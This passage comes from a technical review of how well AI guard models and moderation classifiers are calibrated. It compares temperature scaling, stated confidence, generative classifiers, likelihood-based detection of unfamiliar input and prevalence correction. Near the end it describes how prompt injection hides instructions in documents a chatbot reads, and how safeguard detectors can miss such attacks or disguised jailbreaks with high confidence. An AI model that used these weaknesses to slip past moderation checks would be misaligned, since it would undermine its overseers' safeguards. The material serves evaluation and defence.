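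The separate figures for harmful and safe texts show where the errors fall, but they aren't a fair test of calibration. Suppose a classifier gives 100 similar texts a score of 0.7 each, and 70 of them are harmful. It is perfectly calibrated on those texts. On the 70 harmful ones alone, however, it is always right with a confidence of 0.7, a gap of 30 points, and on the 30 safe ones it is always wrong with the same confidence, a gap of 70 points. An operator doesn't know the true label in advance, so checking calibration separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts is more useful. With equal numbers of harmful and safe texts, about 37% of the texts OLMo passes are harmful, and 18% of those it flags are safe.

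### Sending the least confident items to a reviewer

Hu also tested whether confidence helps a human reviewer find mistakes. If a reviewer takes the least confident half of the items, the error rate on the other half falls from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo it falls only from 32.2% to 24.7%, so about a quarter of the remaining automatic verdicts would still be wrong. For the better models, most of the benefit comes well before half the items are reviewed. Sending a fifth of them to a reviewer cuts Qwen2.5-32B's error rate from 13.6% to 7.3%.

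For every model, choosing items for review by low confidence worked better than choosing them at random. The results were broadly similar when Hu ranked the items within each benchmark separately, so the benefit did not come simply from sending whole difficult benchmarks to the reviewer. The model with the lowest ECE in the ranking gained the least from review, which supports Ferrer and Ramos's advice against using calibration measures to choose between finished systems.

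### Why temperature scaling worked in one test

The main difference is the data used to fit the temperature. Hu pooled the items from all seven benchmarks, fitted each model's temperature on a random half and measured ECE on the other half, so the two halves had the same mix of texts and labels. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest and applied it to datasets with different kinds of text, labelling rules and shares of harmful items. A new operator with no labelled data can likewise only use a temperature fitted on other data.

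In an additional experiment, Liu and colleagues fitted new temperatures on 100 examples from the WildGuardMix training set and tested them on the WildGuardMix test set. The table gives the ECE in per cent.

| Guard model | Prompts: unscaled | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix | Responses: unscaled | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
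| Llama Guard | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

Temperatures from matching data reduced the error in all six cases, while the temperature from XSTest increased it in two. But those from matching data removed only 18% to 30% of the error, compared with 64% to 83% in Hu's test, so matching the data can't be the whole explanation.

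Other differences may explain the rest. Training and test examples from one collection resemble each other less than random halves of the same pool do. Liu and colleagues searched only for temperatures up to 5, and five of Hu's six models needed higher ones, so a very overconfident guard model might have stayed overconfident. Hu also rescaled only the general-purpose models, so it is unclear whether the four guard models would have improved as much.

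Pooling probably makes Hu's result look better than any single benchmark would, because a temperature that suits seven benchmarks together can be wrong for each of them. On BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses, OLMo was right half of the time and had an ECE of 44.6% before scaling, which implies an average confidence of about 94%. Dividing the log-odds by 2.7 reduces a confidence of 94% to 74%, which is still far too high for a model with that accuracy.

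A fitted temperature may also stop working if the operator changes the instructions. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" for four of the models on three benchmarks. On descriptions of moral and immoral acts, the swap raised the share of benign items that OLMo flagged from 3% to 73% and lowered the share of harmful items it missed from 80% to 2%. Rewording the instructions without changing the letters had much less effect. OLMo's answers evidently depend partly on the order of the options, a bias similar to the one blank-input tests found in guard models.

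### Asking a model how confident it is

An operator can also prompt a language model to rate its own confidence instead of using its token probabilities. Hu had each model give a rating from 1 to 10 along with its verdict. The stated confidence had a lower ECE than the token probabilities for all six models. The ECE was 4.0% instead of 12.7% for OLMo, and 18.9% instead of 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

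Token probabilities were better than stated confidence at ranking items by how likely they were to be wrong, again for all six models. AURC measures this as the average error rate on the automated items as their share grows from the most confident few to all of them. For Qwen2.5-32B, AURC was 0.048 with token probabilities and 0.067 with stated confidence. Temperature scaling also removes most of stated confidence's advantage in calibration. After scaling, token probabilities had a lower ECE than unscaled stated confidence for every model except OLMo. An operator who can read the token probabilities and has some labelled data therefore has little reason to prefer stated confidence.

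Coarse ratings are a particular problem when false alarms must be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compares the two kinds of confidence in safety classification at a threshold that flags only 1% of safe texts. On several datasets, stated confidence caught no harmful texts at that threshold, probably because models use only a few round numbers. If 5% of safe texts share the highest rating, the operator has to flag either all of them or none.

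The same weakness appears outside moderation. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that stated confidence did worse under a stricter evaluation, while token probabilities held up. It proposes using the probabilities of the digits in the stated number. If a model writes "95" with a probability of 60% but gave "85" a probability of 40%, the weighted average is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 85 = 91, which distinguishes this text from one where the model was certain of "95".

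Researchers who compared stated confidence with token probabilities on other tasks have reached conflicting conclusions about which is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can depend on the metric, even when the answers are the same. In Hu's results, for example, stated confidence does better on ECE but worse on error ranking.

### Guard models against general-purpose models

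Hu ran the four guard models, each with its own instructions, on six of the seven benchmarks. Hu left out the benchmark on moral judgement because guard models are not meant to judge ethics in general.

| | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% | 0.140 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 0.094 |
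| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% | 0.174 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% | 0.083 |

All four guard models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the average general-purpose model, but Llama-3.1-8B accounts for much of the difference. The other five general-purpose models had an average ECE of about 17%, slightly below ShieldGemma's. WildGuard and Aegis were still clearly better than that average, though each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the six benchmarks. Across the pairs of guard model and benchmark with no known overlap, the average ECE was 13%.

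ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, mostly because its written policy covers only four kinds of harm. Its answers may be correct under that policy, since the benchmark's labels are based on a broader one.

The comparison also leaves out temperature-scaled general-purpose models. After scaling, five of the six had an ECE of about 5% or less, lower than any unscaled guard model's. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Hu pooled the benchmarks for the scaled models and averaged over them for the guard models. Still, an operator with several hundred suitable labelled examples might get better probabilities from a scaled general-purpose model than from an unscaled guard model.

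### Newer guard models and what their developers report

Most of the models in both tests are now old. The guard models date from 2023 and 2024, and Meta has since replaced Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4. *Safety-Flag* appeared in July 2026, but none of its six main language models is newer than early 2025. Hu also included gpt-5.4-mini, a more recent OpenAI model, for reference. It missed 19.4% of harmful items and flagged 9.7% of benign ones. OpenAI's service does not provide this model's token probabilities, so Hu could not calculate a comparable ECE.

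Lek and colleagues measured the calibration of newer guard models that compete with their own, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard had an average ECE of 13.8%, although it was the best at ranking harmful texts above safe ones. This figure comes from a competitor, and the datasets differ from those in the 2024 test, but it gives no sign that newer discriminative guard models have solved the calibration problem.

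Liu and colleagues urged developers to publish calibration results with every new guard model, and at least some now do. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents ResponseGuard, a guard model for images and text that outputs only a label. Its ECE was 4.3%, which temperature scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. Its developers claim that its confidence tracks its accuracy across the whole range.

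The developers compared it with a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. That model gave 99.8% of texts a score of practically 0 or 1. When the developers set the threshold so that only 1% of safe content was flagged, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful content it catches). The reasoning a model writes usually determines the label before the model reaches it, so the label's token probability is a poor measure of how doubtful the case was. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because it cannot separate texts that have the same score.

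Reasoning does not always worsen calibration. Hu tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had trained to reason, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.9%, compared with 36.8% for the original. Much of the improvement came from better verdicts, because the reasoning version stopped flagging nearly everything as harmful.

An adjustable threshold, such as the one in OpenGuardrails, works as long as more harmful texts get higher scores, whether or not a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of harm. Offering one is therefore not a claim that the scores are calibrated. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their test because they did not consider those services' scores simple probabilities.

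Independent comparisons don't report calibration either. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers current products, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and OpenAI's moderation service. The company ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA. It converted every answer into "safe" or "unsafe" and reported the share of unsafe content caught, the share of safe content allowed, F1 and speed. A buyer can use these results to choose a product that blocks the right texts, but not to decide which of its verdicts a person should check.

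## Whether generative classifiers are better calibrated and easier to audit

The guard models that did poorly in the 2024 and 2026 calibration tests were all discriminative, so their results do not show how a generative one would have done. The evaluation of LLaDA-Guard, which scores a text under each label, comes closest to a direct test. Lek and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 8.75% for it, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard also had the best average F1 on seven safety benchmarks kept out of its training, and made fewer high-confidence mistakes.

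The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generative training, because LLaDA-Guard's training also includes a discriminative objective and the two guard models have different base models and training data. The figures come from LLaDA-Guard's own developers. No one appears to have published a calibration test of a guard model trained only to model the text under each label, so the best evidence on purely generative classifiers comes from other text classification tasks.

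### Five approaches on nine text collections

Kasa and colleagues at Amazon trained five kinds of classifier on nine text datasets. One dataset contains about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language without hate speech, or neither.

| Approach | Type | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Discriminative | The label, given the whole text |
| Label-first language model | Generative | Each token, given the label and the earlier tokens |
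| Label-last language model | Pseudo-generative | Each token, then the label |
| Masked language model | Pseudo-generative | Hidden tokens, given the visible ones |
| Text diffusion | Generative | The original text, given a version with some or all tokens masked |

The team built each classifier with 1, 6 and 12 layers and trained each version on anywhere from 128 examples to the full collection. All models started from random weights, with no pretraining. The team repeated each combination three times, for a total of 2,835 runs.

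With 12 layers and few examples, the label-first and diffusion models were more accurate than the encoder, which is consistent with Ng and Jordan's theory. With all the data, the masked model was the most accurate. With one layer, only the encoder kept improving as the team added data.

The calibration results favoured the encoder. On film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, it was well calibrated at every sample size, while the masked model needed a lot of data to match it. When data were scarce, the 12-layer label-first model was better calibrated than the label-last one on seven of the nine collections. The diffusion model has no ECE because the version the team used gives each label a probability of 0 or 1. Making a model larger left its calibration unchanged or made it worse.

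With few labelled examples, the generative models were more accurate, but the encoder's probabilities were more reliable. Kasa and colleagues warn that generative models could be risky in applications that need calibrated probabilities, especially with unbalanced datasets such as the hate-speech tweets.

Part of the problem on unbalanced collections may be easy to fix. The label-first model picks the label under which the text is most probable, regardless of how common each label is. In the tweet collection's training data, 77.5% of examples are offensive, 16.7% are neither and 5.8% are hate speech. If the model's probabilities also leave out prevalence, a tweet that is equally probable under "offensive" and "hate speech" gets the same score for both. But offensive tweets are 13 times as common as hate speech, so the split between the two should be 93 to 7. Adding the logarithm of each label's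 prevalence to the text's log-probability under that label would correct this. The correction would make much less difference on the film reviews, where the most common grade is only about twice as common as the rarest.

Kasa and colleagues also damaged the test texts at random and recorded how much damage it took to lower F1 by 10%. The table shows the results for the 12-layer models trained on all the data.

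| | Encoder | Label-first | Label-last | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens deleted | 51.1% | 37.8% | 46.7% | 34.4% | 54.4% |
| Tokens replaced | 32.2% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 31.1% | 35.6% |

Diffusion models learn to restore damaged text, which probably explains their good result. The label-first model was less robust than the encoder, so modelling the text does not by itself protect a classifier against damaged input.

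Two limits of the study matter for moderation. Apart from this artificial damage, the training and test texts came from the same distribution, and Kasa and colleagues say their findings may not hold under distribution shift. They also left pretrained models, the starting point for guard models, for future work.

### When a shortcut stops working

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested what happens when a misleading cue no longer predicts the label. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, very few blond people are men, so a classifier can learn to use gender as a cue for hair colour and then misclassify many blond men. Li and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on the group where each classifier did worst. For Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, they measured accuracy on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training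 images.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Best discriminative" is the highest accuracy on the shifted data from ordinary training or any of three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

| Benchmark | Ordinary data: standard discriminative | Ordinary data: generative | Shifted data or worst group: standard discriminative | Best discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
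| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on the shifted data in all five benchmarks and on ordinary data in three. But the evidence for it is weakest on CivilComments, the benchmark closest to moderation, where it misclassified 20.2% of ordinary comments, compared with 9.4% for the standard discriminative classifier. It scored 3.3 points higher on the worst group than the best discriminative method, which trains on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, but 10.3 points lower on ordinary comments.

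The team also trained one language-model architecture on CivilComments in three ways. It classified 35.7% of the worst group correctly with ordinary discriminative training, 35.4% when trained to predict the text and then the label, and 61.4% when the label came before the text. Learning to model the text therefore helped only when the model also learned how the label affects the text. Putting the label last takes less compute, but it showed none of the benefit here. The 26-point gap overstates the advantage over a good discriminative classifier, because the encoder in the main comparison reached 53.3%.

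Li and colleagues give the same explanation as other supporters of generative classifiers: a model that has to predict every token keeps learning after it finds a shortcut that works. To test this, they measured the gradient, which determines how strongly an example changes the weights. The gradient soon vanished for most comments in the discriminative model but stayed about the same throughout training in the generative model.

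Part of the CivilComments result may have another explanation. The generative model gives a text the label under which that text is more probable, again without adjusting for prevalence. If toxic comments are a small minority, this makes the model flag too many comments. Its accuracy would then fall on ordinary data but rise on any group that consists of toxic comments. An operator can get a similar effect from a discriminative classifier by lowering its threshold.

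A simulation by Li and colleagues shows that the advantage also depends on how reliable the genuine evidence is. Their data had one genuine measurement that identifies the label, one shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and 1,024 measurements of pure noise. Linear discriminant analysis, the generative method, gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. When the team made the genuine measurement four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. In content moderation, the genuine evidence is often unclear because raters disagree about what counts as harmful, so a generative classifier might lose its advantage on the texts they disagree about.

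### Why better accuracy does not mean better confidence

The findings of Kasa and colleagues are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Kasa and colleagues found that the encoder's probabilities matched the labels on familiar text. Li and colleagues did not measure calibration, but found that generative classifiers were correct more often when a shortcut failed.

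Suppose two classifiers have an average confidence of 95% on the worst group in CivilComments (a figure chosen for illustration). If one is right 61% of the time and the other 53%, they are overconfident by 34 and 42 points. The first is better, but its confidence would still badly mislead an operator who relied on it.

Li and colleagues describe a way to change a generative classifier's probabilities without changing any of its verdicts. It blends the probability of the text under each label with its probability under an unrelated model that ignores the label. Suppose a text has a probability of 4 units under "harmful", 1 under "safe" and 5 under the unrelated model. If the two labels are equally common, the original classifier's score for "harmful" is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. An equal blend gives 4.5 units for "harmful" and 3 for "safe", so the score falls to 0.6. The original and blended classifiers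 have the same accuracy on every test, even though at most one of them can have the right probability for this text.

Assuming the wrong shape for the data can have a similar effect. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) compares classifiers on simulated data, including data from an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few large ones. A generative classifier that assumed this shape had an ECE of 2.4%, while one that assumed a bell-shaped distribution within each class had an ECE of 12.2% with practically the same accuracy. Nobody knows the exact distribution of harmful and safe texts, so we can't tell from high accuracy whether a generative guard model has come close enough to it.

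Kasa and colleagues note that their damage tests seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' claim that generative classifiers are more robust. But deleting tokens at random, which removes good and bad evidence alike, is a different problem from a broken shortcut, which makes one familiar cue misleading but leaves the good evidence in place.

### Whether likelihood is a dependable warning

Supporters of generative classifiers hope that operators can use a low log p(text) to spot unfamiliar prompts. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on images and found that it can fail, as they report in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The model assigned a higher probability to the house numbers than to the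 photographs it was trained on.

The results are in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher probability. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. A model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to new pictures of clothing. The same result occurred with two other kinds of generative model, including one that predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts a text token by token.

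Stopping the training earlier did not help, and neither did averaging five independently trained models. All five made the same mistake, which is relevant to sceptics who propose using several models. However, the failure did not occur in reverse, as a model trained on house numbers did not rate the animals and vehicles as more probable.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the data. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Suppose a model has learned a one-dimensional bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Data from that distribution have an average log-probability density of −1.42. Data from another bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 0.25, lie closer to the peak, so their average is −1.04. Each additional independent dimension of the same kind adds 0.38 to the difference. The team confirmed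 the pattern by making photographs greyer, which reduced their variance and raised their likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed a better test. They argue that ordinary data do not have to lie where the probability is highest. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, so seeing it would be a reason for suspicion. Their test therefore compares an input's likelihood with the usual range for the training data and flags values that are too high as well as those that are too low. It caught the foreign data in several of the cases where the simple test had failed, but it cannot catch foreign data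 whose likelihood falls within the usual range.

Language models have a similar weakness. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) reports that likelihood can be a very poor way to detect text from outside the training distribution, because language models give shorter sentences higher likelihoods regardless of content. A strange prompt of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 100, has a log-likelihood of −46. An ordinary prompt of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 11, has a log-likelihood of −120, so the strange prompt looks more familiar. Dividing by length would correct this example, but repetitive or very predictable text would still look familiar.

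The paper recommends comparing a fine-tuned model with the general language model it came from. Suppose a familiar prompt has a log-likelihood of −120 under the fine-tuned model and −150 under the general one, while a short foreign prompt has −46 under both. The differences are 30 and 0, so the familiar prompt correctly ranks higher. A generative guard model does not provide this comparison automatically, because its score compares "harmful" with "safe".

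Plain likelihood sometimes works better than the ratio, as it did on two collections of spam messages when the models had seen no spam in training. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. This probably makes the messages improbable under both models, so their low likelihood cancels out in the ratio. Plain likelihood may also work better for jailbreaks that disguise words, while the ratio may make fluent requests about unfamiliar topics easier to detect.

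Plain likelihood can also penalise a style of writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) finds that detectors of AI-written text based on absolute likelihood flag too much informal writing by people. It measures this bias with AUROC, the probability that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from another, where 0.5 means no difference between the groups. Comparing the text with what is expected of human writing reduced the bias against informal writers from 0.78 to 0.51, but made the detector worse at recognising text from different AI systems. A moderation team that sends every improbable prompt to a reviewer could similarly end up checking people who write in slang or dialect far more often than others.

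### What an outsider can check

Generative classifiers might still be easier to audit, meaning that someone outside the developer's team, such as a customer or a regulator, could check more about them without taking the developer's word for it. The table applies to an outsider who can run the guard model and see its scores, as well as its log-likelihoods if the model is generative.

| Question | Discriminative guard model | Generative guard model |
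|---|---|---|
| Do its probabilities match the labels? | Needs labelled texts | Needs labelled texts |
| What prevalence does it assume? | Only the developer may know | A separate number that the auditor can change |
| Which words led to the verdict? | The auditor must change the text and compare scores | The model gives a value for each token |
| Is the text familiar? | Needs a separate language model | The model gives a likelihood, which can mislead |

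Neither generative nor discriminative classifiers have an advantage in calibration, which determines whether an operator can rely on the confidence scores. For either kind, an auditor needs labelled texts that resemble those the classifier handles in use.

The assumed prevalence of harmful content is easier to check in a generative classifier, although developers often leave it at an unrealistic value. LLaDA-Guard assumes that harmful and harmless prompts are equally common, so if only one prompt in a hundred is harmful, its odds of harm are 99 times too high. An auditor can see this assumption and correct it. *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that the two kinds of classifier are equivalent once the prevalence is known. A developer of a discriminative classifier can therefore remove much of the difference by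 publishing the share of harmful texts in its training data. An auditor can then use the classifier's score to calculate how much more probable a text is under one label than under the other, but not how probable it is overall.

Token-level evidence is an advantage, but LLaDA-Guard's values are estimates. The model adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens it hides and scales the total to the length of the prompt. Suppose it hides 10 of 40 tokens and the totals are −24 under "unsafe" and −25 under "safe". Multiplying by 4 gives −96 and −100, a difference of 4 and a score of 0.98. If another choice of 10 tokens gave a difference of only 0.5 before scaling, the score would be 0.88. Averaging over several choices reduces this variation, but an auditor still needs to know which tokens the model hid to reproduce a score exactly.

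Lek and colleagues also used the token values to find and rewrite the risky parts of unsafe prompts, which made 60.7% of the prompts safe on average. This suggests that the values often point to words that matter, though rewriting part of a harmful prompt might make it safer even if the words to rewrite were poorly chosen.

An auditor can learn a lot about a discriminative guard model by changing its input. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to four guard models one token at a time and recorded how the probability of "unsafe" changed. In a request for credit card details, the discriminative models' scores depended heavily on that phrase, and moving it elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict. The team also made the card's owner fictional to test whether this context affected the scores. Anyone with access to a guard model's scores can repeat this test, whether or not the model is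 generative.

Generative classifiers can be audited by having them generate examples of each label, which discriminative classifiers cannot do. Li and colleagues generated examples from their CelebA classifier at several points in training. Later versions produced blond men more readily, which suggests that the model had come to rely less on gender. An auditor could likewise have a generative guard model produce typical "harmful" prompts and check whether the same nationality or religion keeps appearing. If none does, that would not prove that the model ignores these attributes, since Li and colleagues found that a classifier can reach 90% accuracy while its samples are still poor. Developers may also be reluctant to give outsiders a model that writes harmful prompts on request.

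### How far a model can change before its verdict does

A generative classifier also makes it possible to calculate how wrong the model would have to be for its verdict to change. Detavernier and De Bock (2026) call this robustness quantification in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*. Ordinary uncertainty measures estimate how much uncertainty there is, which is difficult when the new data may differ from the training data in unknown ways. Robustness can be calculated without that estimate and without any data from the new population.

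Their global measure mixes the model with an arbitrary other distribution, which gets a weight of ε. In the worst case, that distribution gives all its probability to the same item with the competing label. Let Δ be the probability of the item together with its chosen label, minus its probability together with the runner-up. The verdict changes when the weight of the other distribution makes up for this lead, which happens when ε = (1 − ε) × Δ. Solving for ε gives the measure:

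robustness = Δ / (1 + Δ)

Suppose a classifier looks only at which of several phrases a prompt contains. Of all prompts, 8% are harmful and contain one particular phrase, while 2% are safe and contain it. For a rarer phrase, the figures are 0.08% and 0.02%. Both phrases give a score of 0.8, but the robustness is 0.057 for the first and 0.0006 for the second. A much smaller error in the model could therefore overturn the verdict on the rarer phrase, and the score alone does not show this.

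The local measure changes individual probabilities in the model, such as how often a feature occurs under each label, but keeps the model's structure fixed. A search then finds the smallest change that would reverse the classification.

Detavernier and De Bock compared the two robustness measures with six uncertainty measures, including plain confidence and disagreement among ten models. They used naive Bayes and generative forests, which are related to decision trees, on 14 small datasets about subjects such as credit, heart disease and students' marks. For each measure, they removed the least reliable verdicts step by step and averaged the accuracy of those that remained.

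The local measure ranked the errors best on 6 of the 14 datasets with naive Bayes and on 7 with generative forests. No uncertainty measure did so on more than 3. When the team trained naive Bayes on only 50 examples and changed 20% of the feature values in the training data, the local measure ranked the errors best on 9 datasets. The global measure was not competitive in either setting.

Many of the differences were small, and the local measure sometimes did clearly worse than confidence. With naive Bayes on the full data, it scored 0.889 on a dataset of adults' incomes, compared with 0.919 for confidence. The largest gain came with generative forests on students' mathematics results, where it scored 0.962, compared with 0.777 for confidence. Combining a robustness measure with an uncertainty measure often gave a better ranking than either alone, but the fitted weights were not always well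 chosen. For naive Bayes with the local measure, all the weight went to uncertainty on five datasets, including one where the local measure was better on its own.

These experiments tested error ranking, not calibration. A robustness of 0.057 is not a probability of being right, and it does not measure how much the new data actually differ from the old. A verdict can be robust and still wrong if a phrase has completely changed its meaning.

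None of the datasets contained text, and the global measure would be hard to use on text. A 50-token prompt can easily have a log-probability of −124, or a probability of about 1 in 10^54. Its robustness would be practically zero whatever label the classifier gave it, and longer prompts would nearly always rank as less robust than short ones. The local measure avoids multiplying everything into one tiny number, but Detavernier and De Bock have calculated it only for models far simpler than a language model. They suggest extending it to more complex architectures, starting with image classification.

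## What happens to confidence when inputs change

If only the share of harmful texts has changed and the operator knows the new share, a short calculation gives the right score for every text.

### When only the prevalence changes

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is harmful are the product of two factors:

odds of harm = [p(text | harmful) / p(text | safe)] × [p(harmful) / p(safe)]

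A change in prevalence affects only the last factor, the prevalence odds. To correct a score, the operator therefore replaces the old prevalence odds with the new ones:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on data in which half the prompts are harmful, and an operator uses it on traffic in which 1% are. The odds that a random prompt is harmful fall from 1 to 1/99. A prompt that scores 0.90 then has odds of 9/99 of being harmful, which is a probability of about 8%.

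A confidence score of 0.90 can be accurate on test prompts but far too high on real traffic, where harmful prompts are rarer. Suppose 9% of harmful prompts and 1% of safe ones score 0.90. In a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts, 90 harmful and 10 safe prompts get that score, so 90% of them are harmful. In real traffic with 1,000 harmful and 99,000 safe prompts, 90 harmful and 990 safe prompts get that score, so only about 8% of them are harmful.

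| Score when 50% are harmful | When 10% are | When 1% are | When 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

If the share of harmful texts falls from 50% to 1%, correcting for the change subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds of every score. This is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −4.6. It keeps the scores in the same order, so the classifier separates harmful texts from safe ones as well as before. An operator who wants to block texts with at least a 20% chance of being harmful can either correct the scores and set the threshold at 0.2, or keep the old scores and raise the threshold to 0.96.

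The operator has to know what prevalence of harmful content the old scores are based on. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that this is usually the share of harmful texts in the training data. If the developer weighted the labels differently in training, those weights determine it instead. If the weights balance the two labels, the scores are based on a prevalence of 50%, even if only 5% of the training texts were harmful.

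The correction is valid only under label shift, when the proportion of harmful texts changes but harmful and safe texts each look the same as before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) assumes this in its derivation. The assumption often fails in content moderation. Developers often train on safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about the history of explosives, and ordinary traffic contains far fewer of these. If only 0.1% of the safe prompts in real traffic score 0.90, instead of 1%, the 100,000 prompts contain 90 harmful and 99 safe ones with that score. The probability that a prompt with that score is harmful is then 48%, so the corrected score of 8% is much too low. A wave of attacks can also break the assumption, because it may both raise the prevalence of harmful text and bring new kinds of it.

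The correction also doesn't remove existing errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log-odds stays the same size after the correction. The resulting error in the probability can still grow. If the right score at 50% prevalence is 0.90 and the classifier gives 0.96, it is off by 6 points. At 1% prevalence, the right score is 0.08 and the corrected score is 0.20, which is off by 12 points.

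### Why unfamiliar texts can get extreme scores

When the texts themselves change, no formula gives the new scores. A simple linear classifier shows what can go wrong. Suppose it counts words for weapons and computes

log-odds of harm = 1.5 × (number of weapon words) − 3

and suppose that no training prompt had more than four such words.

| Weapon words | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
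| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 15 | 0.9999997 |

A museum catalogue page with 12 weapon words gets the highest score, although the classifier was never trained on anything like it. The score depends on how far a text is from the boundary between the labels, where the log-odds are zero, and not on how far it is from the training data. Temperature scaling doesn't solve this. A temperature of 3 lowers the catalogue page's score to 0.993, but a page with 24 weapon words would still score 0.99998.

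The same classifier can be wrongly confident that a text is safe. If someone asks for a weapon using slang that was missing from the training data, the classifier detects no weapon words and scores the request 0.05, the same as a request for a cake recipe.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that many neural networks can be highly confident about inputs unlike any they were trained on. A ReLU network sets negative internal values to zero, which divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with a linear function in each. If we multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the log-odds grow in proportion to the input and confidence approaches 1. The proof assumes only that no two labels have the same slopes in that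 region. Hein and colleagues note that neither temperature scaling nor an option to reject doubtful inputs would catch these cases.

A network's high confidence on inputs far from its training data comes from its design. Hein and colleagues proved that a network based on distances to its training examples divides its confidence almost evenly between the labels when an input is far from all of them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network and proves that this class outscores the original labels far from the training data.

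The theorem doesn't apply directly to guard models because it assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, as Hein and colleagues point out, and a language model has a fixed vocabulary. Most current language models also rescale their internal vectors before computing the logits, so the log-odds have a maximum. But log-odds of 7 give a confidence of 0.999, and guard models reach that level easily.

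### Attacks that detectors confidently miss

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured how confident three prompt injection detectors are about the attacks they miss. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document, such as an email, that a chatbot will read. The detectors were two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 and one from ProtectAI. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a standard collection, then used the same threshold on other collections.

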